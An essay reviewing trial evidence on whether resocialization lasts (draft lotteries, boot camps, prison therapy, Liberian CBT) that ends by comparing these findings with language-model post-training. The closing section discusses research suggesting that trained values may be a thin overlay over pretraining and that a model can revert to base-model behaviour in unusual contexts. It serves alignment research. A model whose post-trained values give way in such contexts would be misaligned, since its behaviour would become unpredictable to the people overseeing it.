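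Crime data don't depend on who answers a survey. According to Ertola Navajas and colleagues, an earlier study of the Argentine lottery found that conscription raised the likelihood of a criminal record. J-PAL's *Military Conscription and Crime in Argentina* describes that study's sample as men with criminal records born between 1929 and 1965. Jakobsen and Serritzlew cite a study of the Danish lottery that found conscription reduced crime. If both results are right, service had different effects in the two countries, and survey methods can't explain the whole disagreement.

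The obvious political explanation is that Argentina's armed forces had repeatedly seized power and Denmark's hadn't. A conscript whose officers thought civilians unfit to govern might well come to agree with them. But Ertola Navajas and colleagues found no significant difference between men who served under the dictatorship and men who served under democracy. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because officers' opinions may not have changed with the government, and a sample of 1,133 is too small to compare subgroups precisely.

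Ronconi and Ramos-Toro found that service had a more favourable effect on civic values after the return to democracy in 1983 than before it, by 0.46 standard deviations. Conscripts also tended to adopt the economic outlook of the government they served under. Those who served under the interventionist president Raúl Alfonsín became more favourable to regulation, while those who served under his pro-market successor, Carlos Menem, became less so. But the estimated fall for Menem's conscripts is 84 percentage points, which is too large to believe, even if the direction is right, because only about half of the men with safe lottery numbers agreed with the question.

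Length of service explains little of any difference between the Argentine and Danish results. Argentine conscripts served for at least a year, only about three months longer than the Danish average, and Ertola Navajas and colleagues found no significant difference for navy conscripts, who served up to twice as long as the others. The time since service can't explain the weaker Danish effects either, because the Argentine surveys took place longer after service. The political setting seems the most plausible source of any real difference, but there are only two countries to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

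### Vietnam: the threat of the draft and service itself

The Vietnam-era American draft lotteries assigned numbers to dates of birth. The army called men up in order, reaching number 195 from the 1969 lottery, 125 from the 1970 lottery and 95 from the 1971 lottery. Many men with low numbers still did not serve, and many others had already enlisted or obtained deferments. Green and Hyman-Metzger (2024), in *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes*, estimate that having a number that was called raised the probability of serving by 17 percentage points among white men born from 1950 to 1952, but by only about 2 points among those born from 1944 to 1949.

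For most men, then, a low number brought the threat of going to war without the experience of army life, and a threat can change attitudes too. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker studied 260 men whom researchers had first interviewed as high-school students in 1965. According to Green and Hyman-Metzger's *Supplementary Material* (2024), the college-bound men with low numbers were more opposed to war in 1973, more liberal and more likely to have backed the Democrat George McGovern against Richard Nixon. Military service did not explain these differences, so dividing them by the share who served would not give the effect of the army.

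The broader shift towards liberalism was smaller in the 1982 and 1997 interviews. Views of the Vietnam War still differed, and men who had switched parties tended to stay with their new one. Once a man has acted on a decision and told his friends about it, the decision may last longer than the feeling that led to it.

*Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes* (Green, Davenport and Hanson, 2018) reports a survey of draft-eligible men, conducted between 2014 and 2016, that found no appreciable effect of draft risk on a wide range of political attitudes. A large database of registered voters also showed no difference in turnout or party registration. These results make a large, general and permanent effect of draft risk unlikely, but they can't exclude a moderate effect on the small share of men who served only because of their lottery number.

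Green and Hyman-Metzger tried to isolate the effect of service by studying white men born from 1950 to 1952. They used the General Social Survey, the American survey in which Kiley and Vaisey had found so little lasting change. The army was racially integrated by then, and they expected men who served in it to become less prejudiced. Across 20 questions and indexes about race, having a call-up number made men's opinions more tolerant by an average of 0.07 standard deviations. Only about one man in six was a complier, whose service depended on his number, so the implied effect of serving was six times larger, about 0.43 standard deviations.

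The effect seems to have faded. Green and Hyman-Metzger estimated a call-up effect of 0.178 in 1978, which declined by about 0.0055 a year:

$$0.178 - 0.0055 \times 32 \approx 0.$$

On this straight-line estimate, no effect remained by about 2010. The actual decline may have been less steady. Men may have become more tolerant after serving alongside Black soldiers, then gradually become less so after returning to mostly white neighbourhoods and workplaces. Or other white men may have become just as tolerant as the country changed.

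Two comparisons support the idea that service mattered. The lottery had no liberalizing effect on men born before 1950, for whom it hardly changed who served, or on men born in 1953, who received numbers but were never called up. However, Green and Hyman-Metzger had originally planned to include the older men in the main group and separated them only after noticing how few had served because of the lottery. That change was sensible, but it gave them another chance to find a pattern. They had also planned to examine so many outcomes that the results on race aren't statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The finding is promising, but another survey needs to confirm it.

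Zhang and Lee (2025), in *Military Service and Immigrants' Integration*, examined about 28,500 immigrant men in the 2000 census. Those who had served were much better integrated by measures such as citizenship, use of English and marriage. This advantage disappeared when Zhang and Lee used the draft lottery to remove self-selection, probably because immigrants who already felt more American were more likely to join up. The lottery moved only about 7 men in 100 into service, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, but the simple comparison with non-veterans was clearly misleading.

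Bleemer (2026), in *The Vietnam War and Racial Integration*, combined the lottery with administrative voter data and did find lasting effects on Black and Native American veterans. They became more likely to marry white spouses, live in integrated neighbourhoods and identify as Republicans. For white veterans, the effects were precisely zero. This is consistent with Green and Hyman-Metzger, since a white man can become less prejudiced without moving house or changing party. Better economic prospects may explain part of the effects on Black and Native American veterans. In that case, the army may have changed how they lived and voted by changing their circumstances.

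### Cohorts before and after conscription ended

Most European countries had no suitable lottery, but many abolished conscription in the 1990s and 2000s, so researchers can compare the last men who had to serve with slightly younger men who didn't. Vincenzo Bove and colleagues used this comparison to study trust in institutions. Jakobsen and Serritzlew report that the end of conscription raised men's trust by 0.026 standard deviations and had no effect on women's.

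An effect this small would be invisible in the Danish survey. The sample needed to detect an effect grows with the square of how small the effect is:

$$1{,}101 \times \left(\frac{0.15}{0.026}\right)^2 \approx 37{,}000.$$

A shift of this size would be impossible to notice in an individual, but it might still matter to a government deciding whether to conscript a whole generation.

In *Serving Countries, Shaping Views*, De Luca, Montalbano and Stillman (2025) compared attitudes to immigrants among 36,712 men without university degrees in 21 countries. Men who escaped conscription were 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations more positive about immigrants. Women of the same ages showed no such difference, which makes a general change between generations a less likely explanation. The men who escaped conscription were also 4 percentage points less likely to feel a strong emotional attachment to their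 country, so conscription's effect on national pride may not be unique to Argentina.

These are again effects of the requirement to serve. Many men in the older cohorts avoided service, so the effect on those who served could be larger. But the estimate shrank when De Luca and colleagues compared men born closer to the cut-off, who should be the most alike. They attribute this to the gradual end of conscription in many countries, where few men were still serving in the final years. This explanation is reasonable, and the effect was larger in countries that ended conscription quickly, but the shrinking estimate still makes the comparison less convincing than a lottery.

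De Luca and colleagues found a larger effect among older men, and took this as evidence that early experiences can grow more influential over a lifetime. They acknowledged that the difference could also arise because older men served when armies put more emphasis on the nation. They also found a larger effect among men who served under left-wing governments, perhaps because the army's patriotism contrasted more with what those men heard elsewhere. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro, by contrast, thought conscripts absorbed the views of the government in power. Each explanation fits the data from its own study, which is a reason to be cautious about both.

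### Mixed squads in Norway

None of the lottery studies measured men immediately after basic training and again a few months later, so they can't show how a change develops early on. Gordon Dahl, Andreas Kotsadam and Dan-Olof Rooth took both measurements in a Norwegian army trial, which they describe in Microeconomic Insights. In 2014, they worked with the army's North Brigade to randomly assign female recruits to some squads and not others during an eight-week boot camp.

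A squad usually had six members, who trained together by day and shared a room at night. A mixed squad typically had two women and four men. The researchers surveyed the recruits before they knew whom they would live with, then near the end of boot camp and again at a six-month follow-up. By the end of boot camp, men in mixed squads differed from men in all-male squads on three attitudes:

- The share who thought mixed teams performed at least as well as single-sex teams was 14 percentage points higher.
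- The share who thought men and women should divide housework equally was 8 points higher.
- The share who did not completely reject feminine traits in themselves was 14 points higher.

These are large effects for an eight-week boot camp, closing between 31 and 46 per cent of the gap between men's and women's average attitudes. Some of the men may have given more egalitarian answers because they were sharing a room with women. But men from mixed squads also took military jobs after boot camp with a 22 per cent higher proportion of women than the jobs taken by men from all-male squads. The army tries to give soldiers the roles they want, so Dahl and colleagues think this mainly reflects a change in the men's preferences.

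At the six-month follow-up, the differences in attitude had disappeared. Later records showed no effect on whether the men chose fields of study, occupations or workplaces with more women.

The trial tested the effect of including women in men's squads. Both groups of men had the same eight weeks of drill, shared rooms and early mornings, so comparing them can't show what boot camp itself did to their obedience or patriotism. Only the additional effect of living with women faded within six months, which doesn't show that the effects of basic training fade that quickly.

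Still, the effect disappeared while the men were in the army, so a return to civilian life can't have been the cause. After boot camp, the army assigned everyone to new squads, and the men from mixed squads usually had less contact with women than before. Their new attitudes may have depended on particular roommates, as Kelman's idea of identification would predict. Some men from all-male squads may also have met women in their new units and become more egalitarian. Dahl and colleagues conclude that lasting change may require lasting intervention, but they couldn't test this because no mixed squads stayed together.

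## Randomized trials of religious teaching and rehabilitation

Armies seldom let researchers withhold basic training from some recruits, so the Norwegian trial could only vary who shared a room. Charities and prisons are often more willing to choose participants by lot, because they rarely have enough places for everyone. Their trials can compare people offered a whole programme with people who weren't, and in several, researchers followed both groups for years.

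### Evangelism in the Philippines

People choose their religion, so devout people may have differed from others before they became religious. Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2019), in *Randomizing Religion*, avoided this problem by working with International Care Ministries (ICM), an evangelical Protestant charity that teaches very poor households in the Philippines. Its course has 15 weekly 90-minute meetings, split equally between religion, health and earning a living. The religious lessons teach that people can't earn their way into heaven, and that they should respond to God's grace by doing good works. These include saving money, not wasting it on gambling and drink, and treating everyday work as sacred.

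ICM recruited 160 local pastors, each of whom picked two communities at least ten kilometres apart where they didn't already minister. For some pastors, one community, chosen at random, received the full course and the other received nothing. For the rest, one community received only the religious lessons and the other only the lessons on health and livelihoods. Each pastor therefore taught religion in only one of their two communities.

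The researchers could then compare the full course with the same course without religion, and religion alone with nothing. The first comparison matters because ICM gave food supplements wherever it taught. A family might well feel warmer towards a church that had fed it, but families in the non-religious course received the food too.

The trial covered 6,276 households. Six months after the course ended, households invited to the religious lessons were more religious than those not invited, and their income was 9.2 per cent higher. The extra income came mainly from the person who had attended, usually a woman. Invitees also agreed more with statements such as "I am a very hard worker", so Bryan and colleagues suggest that the lessons raised income by making people more persevering. Despite their higher income, invitees ranked their economic position in the community slightly lower than those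 not invited ranked theirs. Perhaps the lessons had raised their standards, as may have happened to the Australian recruits who felt less tough after training.

Two years later, the differences in religiosity, perseverance and income had disappeared. It is more likely that the invitees drifted back than that the control communities caught up, because a survey of the pastors suggested that the pastors had not gone on to evangelize the control communities.

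A difference in denomination did last. *Randomizing religion* (Bryan, Choi and Karlan, 2020), the final version of the study, reports that 30 months after the course the invitees were less likely to be Catholic and more likely to be Protestant. A researcher would have concluded that the course had converted people permanently or that it had failed, depending on whether they had asked only about denomination or only about how religious the invitees were.

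A religious label can outlast fervour because people keep a label until they have a reason to change it, but have to keep up fervour by praying and going to services. Similarly, some American men who switched parties under the threat of the draft kept their new party after their broader shift towards liberalism had weakened.

Some of the invitees may also have changed only their religious label. Only about 2 per cent of people in either group described themselves as not religious at all, so the course mostly taught people who already had a faith. A woman could move from the Catholic church to the Protestant one and be as devout as before. This is roughly the reverse of religious residue, where people give up the label and keep some of the outlook. The new label may still matter later, since it affects which sermons a family hears for the next twenty years, but a survey at 30 months is too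 early to tell.

The dose was very small. In the communities where ICM kept attendance records, invited households went to 8.9 meetings on average, so a typical household on the full course received roughly four and a half hours of religious teaching over four months, and everyone went home afterwards. It is impressive that this had any effect six months later, but we can learn little from the fading about what a year in a monastery would do.

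### Boot camps for offenders

Correctional boot camps were far more intensive. The first opened in Georgia and Oklahoma in 1983 as an alternative to ordinary prison, and they spread quickly across the United States. Inmates often arrived as a squad, had their heads shaved and learned at once to stand at attention. They wore uniforms, addressed the guards by military titles, and spent their days on drill and physical training. Misbehaviour was punished immediately with push-ups. Inmates typically stayed for three months. If Goffman's stripping process reliably prepared people for new values, these camps should have been a good place to observe the effect.

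Wilson, MacKenzie and Ngo (2005), in *Effects of Correctional Boot-Camps on Offending*, combined 32 studies covering 43 camps, most of which measured reoffending about a year after release. They expressed the results as odds ratios. The odds of reoffending are the share of people who reoffend divided by the share who don't, so if 40 per cent reoffend, the odds are 0.4 divided by 0.6, or 0.67. For boot camps, the ratio was

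$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{odds of reoffending in the comparison group}}{\text{odds of reoffending after boot camp}},$$

which means that a figure above 1 favours the camps. The average was 1.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.14. If 40 per cent of the comparison group reoffended, about 39.5 per cent of boot-camp graduates would too, and the true figure would plausibly lie between 37 and 43.

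Only four of the studies assigned offenders at random. Their results slightly favoured the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so better research methods would probably not have shown that the camps worked.

The comparison group had usually been in prison or jail or, if they were juveniles, in some other residential institution. The studies therefore compared one total institution with another. They show that adding drill and shaved heads to confinement made no difference on average, but they don't show whether either kind of confinement changed people. The Argentine draft lottery makes the result less surprising, because a year of real military service left men no more disciplined decades later.

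Results also varied widely around the average, with some camps clearly better than prison and others clearly worse. Camps with counselling did better than those without, especially among juveniles, and camps with aftercare did slightly better. But even the camps with a strong emphasis on rehabilitation were not significantly better than the alternatives. The longer version of the review, *Effects of Correctional Boot Camps on Offending* (Wilson, MacKenzie and Mitchell, 2003), discloses that MacKenzie had already argued in print that boot camps without therapy and aftercare don't work. This calls for some caution about the comparisons between types of camp, where researchers have to decide what counts as a strong emphasis. It matters less for the overall average.

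Wilson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that boot camps may improve inmates' attitudes and make them less impulsive. If so, the camps changed what inmates said about themselves without changing how often they reoffended. The inmates may have said what the staff wanted to hear, or they may have meant it and then gone home to the same friends and lack of work. Unlike soldiers who finish basic training, these offenders did not go on to a unit that expected the same conduct.

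### Psychological programmes in prison

Most rehabilitation in prison relies on discussion and teaching rather than drill. In *Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2021) found 29 randomized trials of such programmes, with 9,443 participants in seven countries. The programmes ranged from a single session to a year. All the trials measured reoffending from official records, so participants could not skew the results by giving the answers they thought researchers wanted.

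Beaudry and colleagues divide the programme group's odds by the comparison group's, so a ratio below 1 favours the programme. Across all 29 trials the ratio was 0.72, an apparently worthwhile reduction that may be exaggerated because most of the trials were small. If twenty prisons each tried a useless course on 20 men, luck alone would make it look very effective in two or three of them, and researchers would be most likely to write up those trials and journals to publish them.

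A statistical test found signs of this pattern. When Beaudry and colleagues kept only trials with at least 50 people in the programme group, the ratio rose to 0.87 and was no longer statistically significant. With a minimum of 100 people, it was 0.90. The table converts the main results into reoffending rates, on the assumption that 40 per cent of people would reoffend without the programme.

| Programme | Reoffending after the programme | 95% interval |
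|---|---|---|
| Boot camps, compared mainly with prison | 40% | 37–43% |
| Psychological programmes, all 29 trials | 32% | 27–38% |
| At least 50 people in the programme group | 37% | 31–43% |
| At least 100 people in the programme group | 38% | 32–43% |
| Larger trials of cognitive behavioural therapy | 40% | 32–49% |
| Therapeutic communities (two trials) | 30% | 23–38% |

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice the automatic thoughts that lead them into trouble and to practise responding differently. A 2007 review estimated that CBT reduced reoffending by 20 to 30 per cent, but the review included programmes outside prison. In the larger randomized trials in prison, the ratio for reoffending was 1.00, meaning no difference between the treated and control groups, and only one trial in six found a significant reduction.

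Beaudry and colleagues suggest that these programmes lack any link to support after release and do nothing about housing, work or money. Bouton's work on how old responses return in a different context would suggest a similar problem, since a man who learns to control his temper in a prison classroom has to use the skill somewhere else. But the trials measured only reoffending after release, so they can't show whether the men had learned something that then faded or had never learned much.

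The confidence intervals are also too wide to rule out a useful effect. In trials with at least 50 people in the programme group, the results are compatible with a fall in reoffending from 40 to 31 per cent. Attrition left researchers with reoffending data for only 6,528 of the 9,443 participants, and Beaudry and colleagues judged just two of the trials to have a low risk of bias. The average programme probably has a small effect or none, and its reputation seems to have come largely from weak studies.

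### Amity and its aftercare

The exception in the table is the therapeutic community, a residential programme where participants share responsibility for daily life and examine each other's conduct in group meetings. One of the two trials studied Amity, which occupied a 200-man housing unit in a medium-security prison in San Diego. Men with drug problems volunteered for it and lived there for the last 9 to 12 months of their sentences.

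According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates programmes, residents earned more responsible positions through hard work, acted out unresolved situations from their lives and watched themselves on video. Prisoners serving life sentences who had given up drugs were available as mentors at any hour. This arrangement fits Schein's view that prisoners changed by identifying with someone further along in the process. Graduates could spend up to a year in Vista, a residential programme outside prison that continued the same curriculum.

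There were more eligible volunteers than beds, so the researchers filled places at random. Of 715 men, 425 received a place and 290 formed the control group. *Amity Prison TC Evaluation* (Wexler, Deleon and colleagues, 1999) reports outcomes for the men one year after release, and for some of them after two. *Three-Year Reincarceration Outcomes for Amity In-Prison Therapeutic Community and Aftercare in California* (Wexler, Melnick and colleagues, 1999) and *Amity Prison-Based Therapeutic Community* (Prendergast, Hall and colleagues, 2004) report later results. The table gives the share of men who had returned to prison, using figures from CrimeSolutions. Only the top two rows compare randomly assigned groups.

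| Group | Two years | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All men with a place in Amity** | 43.3% | not significantly different from control | 75.7% |
| **Control group** | 67.1% | 75.0% | 83.4% |
| Left Amity early | 57.5% | 82% | – |
| Finished Amity, no aftercare | 48.8% | 79% | – |
| Started aftercare, soon dropped out | 60.0% | – | – |
| Finished Amity and aftercare | 14.0% | 27% | – |

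The intention-to-treat effect fell from 24 percentage points at two years to 8 at five years. Some of this drop is fade-out, but the early figure may also have been unusually favourable, because the two-year analysis included only 263 of the 715 men, while the five-year analysis included 576.

The effect was significant at two and five years but not at three, which could easily happen even if the effect at three years was as large as the one at five. The three-year study compared 289 men from Amity with 189 controls, and in groups of that size chance alone can produce a gap of about 8 points. The five-year effect is itself uncertain, with a plausible range from about 1 to 14 points.

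Prendergast and colleagues also analysed how long the men stayed out before their first return to prison. Once they adjusted for age and treatment after release, a place in Amity no longer made a difference. Amity may still have helped, because only men from Amity could go on to Vista. If it helped mainly by leading men into aftercare, adjusting for aftercare would hide that benefit. The trial also cannot fully isolate the effect of the prison programme, because the men with a place received both Amity and the chance of Vista.

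After two years, 14 per cent of the men who finished aftercare were back in prison, compared with 67 per cent of the control group. Beaudry and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the men in the trial with links to community services eventually returned to custody, compared with 86 per cent of those without. These figures may not justify the conclusion that treatment fails inside prison and succeeds outside it.

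But the men chose whether to continue, and those who volunteered were probably more determined to stay off drugs. A man also had to stay out of prison to finish aftercare, so one who was arrested in the second month couldn't become a graduate. The graduate group therefore excluded some of the failures by definition.

A simple calculation shows how misleading the comparison could be. Suppose that Amity and Vista had no effect, so 75 per cent of the men with a place in Amity returned to prison within three years, the same as the control group. Suppose also that one in ten of them was the sort of man who would finish aftercare, and that 27 per cent of these men returned. The rate among everyone else would have to be

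$$\frac{0.75 - 0.1 \times 0.27}{0.9} \approx 0.80.$$

The actual rates were 82 per cent among men who left Amity early and 79 per cent among those who went without aftercare. A programme with no effect could therefore have produced much the same pattern just by sorting the men. The share who finished aftercare is invented. The randomized comparison at five years suggests that the programme did have some effect, but the success of aftercare graduates adds almost nothing to that evidence.

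Sacks, Chaple and Sacks (2012), in *Randomized trial of a reentry modified therapeutic community for offenders*, randomly assigned aftercare to offenders who had both mental disorders and drug problems, and found that a therapeutic community after prison halved the number who returned. This is much better support for aftercare than anything from Amity, because random assignment rules out self-selection. The effect is also smaller than Amity's figures imply. Men there who finished aftercare were about a third as likely to be back in prison after three years as those who went without it. The two groups of offenders were different, but self-selection would also make aftercare at Amity look more effective than it was.

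### Eight weeks of therapy in Liberia

The best evidence that a short programme can have lasting effects comes from Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. After civil war ended there in 2003, a few thousand young men were living by drug dealing, pickpocketing and armed robbery. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (2023), by Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, reports on 999 such men about ten years after they took part in a trial at an average age of 25.

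A public draw decided which men would receive eight weeks of group therapy. Two facilitators met each group of 20 men three times a week for three or four hours, and visited the men at home or at work on the days in between. Most facilitators had themselves been criminals or members of armed groups. They taught the men to plan ahead, control their impulses and deal with anger and threats, and encouraged them to think of themselves as ordinary members of society instead of outcasts. For homework, the men tried progressively harder tasks in real situations.

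After the last week, the researchers invited all 999 men to a second draw, which they hadn't announced in advance. The winners received $200 to spend as they liked. This produced four groups, which received therapy, cash, both or neither.

The researchers combined seven kinds of behaviour and attitude, including theft, drug selling, fighting and carrying a weapon, into an index of antisocial behaviour. The table shows effects in standard deviations, relative to men who received neither therapy nor the grant. Negative numbers mean less antisocial behaviour.

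| Group | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Cash | −0.08 | 0.13 | −0.08 |

Therapy with cash therefore had about the same effect after ten years as after one. The effect of therapy alone seemed to have faded after one year but was back at ten years, when it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. According to the abstract, this ten-year effect is significantly greater than the one-year effect, but the paper's own test doesn't support that. The apparent dip and recovery may be noise.

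At ten years, men in the control group reported an average of 1.8 thefts and robberies in the previous two weeks, and men in both therapy groups reported about half as many. Therapy did not clearly reduce arrests, abuse of partners or deaths.

Almost all of the benefit was among the men who were the most violent and criminal at the start. In the worst quarter, therapy reduced the index by 0.91 standard deviations at ten years, and therapy with cash reduced it by 1.25. In the other three-quarters, the effects were close to zero. Each of the four groups had only about 60 men from the worst quarter, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain, but the average effect of 0.2 seems to combine a large change in some men with little or no change in the rest. This is encouraging for resocialization because the men who changed most were those with the most to unlearn.

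The control group also shows why a trial was necessary. Its members reported 5.7 thefts and robberies every two weeks at the start, and this fell by two-thirds within a year without any treatment. Recruiters had probably met many of the men at an especially bad time in their lives. If the programme had only compared its graduates before and after, all of this decline would have been attributed to the treatment.

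Few people expected these results. Blattman and colleagues asked other scholars who had cited the one-year study to predict the ten-year effects. Almost all of the 30 who replied thought therapy alone would have no effect by then. On average, they expected therapy with cash to keep about a third of its one-year effect, and the researchers themselves had expected much the same.

### Why the therapy lasted

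The larger effect of therapy with cash after one year probably did not come from the men having more money and less need to steal. The cash raised employment and income for only a few months. Most of the men used it to start small businesses such as petty trading, and most of these failed within a year because of theft, illness, bad weather or seizure by the authorities. Cash without therapy also did not reduce crime.

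Blattman and colleagues proposed that the grant worked by giving the men more time to practise their new conduct. A man who had just learned to think of himself as law-abiding could pay for food, a room and decent clothes without going back to crime, and running a market stall gave him daily practice in planning and keeping his temper. On this view, the new conduct had become a habit by the time the money ran out, and the grant served the same purpose as the booster sessions that some therapists offer months after a course ends.

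The ten-year results make this explanation less convincing. If practice paid for by the grant was essential, the effect of therapy alone should have kept fading, yet at ten years it was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of therapy with cash. Blattman and colleagues acknowledge that the one-year estimate for therapy alone may have been misleadingly low, in which case the cash added less than it appeared to. They still think practice matters, but suggest testing cheaper ways to provide it.

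The researchers also looked for changes in the men's thinking that could explain their change in conduct. After ten years, men who had received both therapy and cash were more patient, including in games played for real money, and had better mental health. There was weaker evidence that their self-control had improved. The researchers found no evidence of a change in identity or values, although the programme had tried hard to produce one. Identity is difficult to measure, so the questionnaire may have missed a change. Taken at face value, though, the results suggest that the men stole less because they had become better at thinking ahead, not because they had come to disapprove of stealing. That would be a lasting change in habits without much internalization of new values.

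The crime figures are all self-reported, because Liberia had no usable official records. A man who had spent eight weeks hearing that theft was wrong might be more reluctant to admit to it. The researchers checked for this after the one-year survey, when Liberian fieldworkers spent several days getting to know 240 of the men and judged for themselves whether the men had engaged in four sensitive behaviours, including theft. Their conclusions matched the survey about 80 per cent of the time, and men who had received therapy were no more likely to hide things than the others. Nobody repeated the check at ten years, but it would be strange if the men still gave the expected answers about robbery after a decade and not about values and drugs, which the sessions had also covered.

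Attrition is less of a concern than in most of these studies. The researchers interviewed 833 men, 93 per cent of those not known to have died, even though many had no fixed address and used aliases.

Unlike participants in a boot camp or a prison course, the men in the Monrovia programme lived at home throughout and practised their new responses among the people and places associated with their old habits. They did not leave a protected setting when the eight weeks ended, so a change of context could not undo what they had learned. This may be why the effects lasted, although the trial did not compare therapy at home with therapy in an institution.

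Becoming a Man suggests that learning at home isn't always enough. The programme offered small-group sessions based on CBT to high-school students in Chicago. In a trial with nearly 5,000 students, arrests fell by about half while the programme was running, but the effect mostly disappeared soon afterwards. But the researchers followed the students for only one to two years. If Blattman and colleagues had stopped after one year, they would have reported that the effect of therapy alone had faded in Monrovia too.

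## Where the comparison with language models holds and where it fails

Several AI researchers have described post-training in terms that could also apply to boot camp. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reasons that because pretraining accounts for most of a model's data and computation, the tendencies acquired then "may be difficult to overwrite". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) suggests that values added after pretraining can be a "thin overlay". Bouton's experiments with rats raise much the same concern about anything learned late.

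Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, go further and propose bringing up a model like a child. It would learn from first-person accounts of someone reading *Moby Dick*, or of a kind grandfather explaining forestry and the duty to look after forests, instead of from plain text. Simple definitions of honesty would come before hard ethical dilemmas. They admit that intuitions about people may mislead, but point out that humans are the only example we have of aligning a generally intelligent organism. That is true, but we can't learn from a single example which features of a human upbringing would matter to a machine.

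The table sets the parts of the analogy side by side.

| In people | In a language model | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood and adolescence | Pretraining | Both are long and broad, but a child lives one life and a model learns from a vast number of authors |
| Basic training, a workshop or a course | Post-training | Both are short and have a chosen aim |
| A sergeant's praise and punishment | Preference judgments and reinforcement-learning scores | A recruit decides how to respond, whereas the algorithm changes the parameters directly |
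| The barracks | The chat format and the training tasks | Both are narrow settings, and conduct may not carry over to others |
| Discharge | Release to users | A discharged soldier goes on learning, whereas released parameters normally stay fixed |
| Old friends and old haunts | Unusual prompts, or further training | A prompt changes the setting for one conversation, while further training changes the model |
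| Dropping out | No close counterpart | Developers can abandon a training run, but a model can't leave one |

Post-training also resembles basic training in teaching new skills alongside new values. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 2.15 million conversations, of which 150,000, or 7 per cent, were about safety. The rest covered science, general chat, following instructions and other subjects, and were closer to the skills training recruits receive, such as learning to strip a rifle.

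### Eight weeks and four billion tokens

A comparison of training budgets makes the analogy look surprisingly exact. A 19-year-old has lived about 991 weeks, and eight of those weeks in boot camp are 0.8 per cent of his life. Tice and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining, followed by about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning:

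$$\frac{8}{991} \approx 0.8\%, \qquad \frac{4}{550} \approx 0.7\%.$$

The match proves nothing, because it depends on the choice of units. Here are some other ways to count the same model's training.

| What to compare | Fine-tuning | Earlier training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 4 billion | 550 billion | 0.7% |
| Conversations with windows of text | 4.3 million | 247 million | 1.7% |
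| All fine-tuning with earlier text about AI | 4 billion | 50 billion | 8% |
| Safety conversations with all earlier text | 0.28 billion | 550 billion | 0.05% |

The second row counts each conversation twice, because fine-tuning went through the data twice, and splits the earlier text into the chunks the model processed at one time (2,048 tokens in pretraining and up to 16,384 in midtraining). The third row uses the share of the earlier text that Tice and colleagues' filter flagged as about AI or sinister non-human minds. The last row assumes that safety conversations were of average length. The highest ratio is more than 150 times the lowest, and none of the four includes the 270,000 preference pairs that came next.

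The comparison changes again when measured by computation. Supervised fine-tuning uses about as much computation per token as pretraining did, but DPO has to process two answers to every prompt, and reinforcement learning needs additional computation to generate answers.

Even a correct count of computation wouldn't measure how far the model moved. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the parameters $\theta$ by

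$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, g,$$

where the gradient $g$ shows how the error depends on each parameter and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a number that developers choose. If they make $\eta$ ten times smaller for post-training, 4 billion tokens may move the model about as far as 400 million would have done at the old rate. If the new examples are so unfamiliar that the gradients are ten times larger, this cancels out. A token the model already predicts almost perfectly changes very little at any learning rate.

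The share of a person's life that a programme takes up is no better a guide to whether its effects will last. The therapy in Monrovia took 72 to 96 hours, about 0.04 per cent of the hours a 25-year-old has lived, and its effects seem to have lasted ten years. Three months in a correctional boot camp is 1 per cent of the same life, but on average it had no advantage over ordinary prison. Since the ratio doesn't predict which programmes have lasting effects on people, it is unlikely to predict which training will last in models.

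### Differences in how people and models change

A recruit can daydream through a lecture or privately reject it, whereas a gradient update doesn't need the model's attention or consent, and in full fine-tuning it can reach every parameter. This makes genuine replacement easier to imagine in a model than in a person. However, such an update may still leave most of the model's existing mechanisms unchanged. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, think training probably favours reusing mechanisms that already work. They compare this with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates.

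Developers also partly control how impressionable a model is, through the learning rate. They usually lower it towards the end of pretraining, so late examples have less effect, but they can raise it again, as Tice and colleagues did for midtraining. Military training can't make a man of 45 as malleable as he was at 19, so even if older adults are hard to change, it doesn't follow that a pretrained model is.

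Models can't drop out of training, which removes the attrition that made cults and aftercare programmes look so effective. But selection can still occur. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) notes that a training process can run many copies of a model, carry forward those that earned rewards and drop the others. A developer may also train several versions and release the one that scores best. A study of only the released models could then overrate the training method, much as a study of only Amity's aftercare graduates overrates the aftercare.

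A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, which helps the effects of post-training last. Some of the fear in Bouton's rats came back when the experimenter waited, but a file of parameters that nobody alters will give the same probabilities for the same input in ten years' time. Nor do the model's surroundings gradually retrain it, as an old neighbourhood can retrain a person who returns there. However, the model can't choose surroundings that support the change, as the Bennington women may have done when they married men who shared their politics. The parameters also stop being fixed if the developer trains the model further, or if someone downloads an open model and fine-tunes it.

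A new context can bring out different behaviour even when the parameters are fixed. This is the closest parallel to Bouton's renewal, in which fear returned as soon as the rat was back in the first box. Marks and colleagues left out the usual markers of a conversation when they asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, for a poem about cats. Instead of writing one, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file's code, as a base model might. They also cite research in which an assistant asked to repeat one word many times eventually produced text resembling its pretraining data.

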